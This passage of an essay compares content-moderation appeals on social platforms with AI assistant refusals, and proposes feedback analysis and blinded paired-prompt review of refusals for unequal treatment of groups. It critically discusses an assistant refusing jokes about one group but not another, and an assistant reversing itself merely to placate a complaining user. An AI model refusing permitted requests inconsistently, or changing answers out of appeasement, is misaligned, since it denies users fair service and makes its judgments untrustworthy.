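The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often a platform makes mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 5 percent of those whose posts were rightly removed do. The platform gets 95 appeals and, if it decides them all correctly, reverses 50. The reversal rate is 53 percent, although only 10 percent of the removals were wrong. According to FIRE, Meta believes that 10 to 20 percent of the millions of removals it makes each day, including those that nobody appeals,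 are mistakes.

These duties don't fit a chatbot's refusal well. The law requires a service to give reasons when it restricts information that a user has provided, but an assistant that declines to write jokes hasn't removed anything the user provided. A developer could still adopt the same three stages voluntarily for serious disputes.

### How a refused request differs from a removed post

Whether a platform removes a post or an AI assistant refuses a request, the person learns that a company's rules or software are blocking what they want to say. The two situations differ in ways that affect how much we can learn about refusals from the platform studies.

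| | Removed post | Refused request |
|---|---|---|
| What the person loses | Something they made and published | A text that doesn't exist yet |
| Who else is involved | Readers, and people who reported the post | Usually nobody |
| What they can compare it with | Other people's posts, which are rarely identical | Their own request with one word changed |
| What record remains | The post, and sometimes a notice naming a rule | The conversation |
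| What they can do next | Complain, and sometimes appeal to an outside body | Reword the request, try again or press a feedback button |

A user usually loses less in a chat than on a social media platform. One of Jhaver's participants was furious about the removal of a post that had taken half an hour to write, while the user asking for a joke has typed only one sentence. But the evidence of unequal treatment is stronger in the chat, because the user's two requests differ only in the group they name, whereas a Reddit moderator can often point to some difference between two posts.

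An explanation given in a private conversation also reaches only one user, so it doesn't help the next person with the same complaint. Other people usually see the exchange only if someone posts a screenshot, which may show the refusal but not the explanation that followed. If a complaint is common, the developer should therefore answer it publicly too.

### What a feedback button or a second look can do

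Developers can use a feedback button to find patterns that no single user or conversation could reveal. If hundreds of people report that the assistant joked about men and refused to joke about women, the developer can run the paired prompts and check whether the difference is real. This works better if the report includes both requests, because the developer can't distinguish a thumbs-down on the refusal alone from any other complaint.

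The thumbs-down button can't replace an appeal, because it doesn't oblige anyone to review the decision, change it or reply. Reports are an unreliable guide to what is wrong. Tamela Gordon, who runs a Facebook group for Black women, told Dwoskin and colleagues that people were constantly reporting the group's posts. A developer that simply trained its model to avoid thumbs-down ratings could let whichever users complained most decide how the model treats groups. The developer should use the reports to choose what to test, and base any change on the results.

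When a user asks an assistant to look again, it can immediately fix some mistakes, such as a chance refusal, a misread request or a test it applied to women but not to men. But the same model, with the same training, makes the second decision, and it now has an unhappy user to placate. If it changes its answer, that could be a correction or mere compliance.

A developer could make the second look more independent by giving both requests, without the user's complaint, to a fresh copy of the model or to a different model. The reviewer would see the requests in random order and judge them by one written test. It could judge them first with the groups' names hidden, to check whether anything else in the requests justified a difference, and then with the names restored. If its answer changed only when the names were restored, the names made the difference, and the assistant would have to defend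 that or write both sets of jokes.

Even this reviewer would belong to the developer, so it couldn't settle a complaint that the developer's test is biased. Because sending every refused joke to an outside body would be absurd, a developer could instead let outsiders examine a random sample of complaints about unequal treatment each year and publish how often they disagreed with the assistant.
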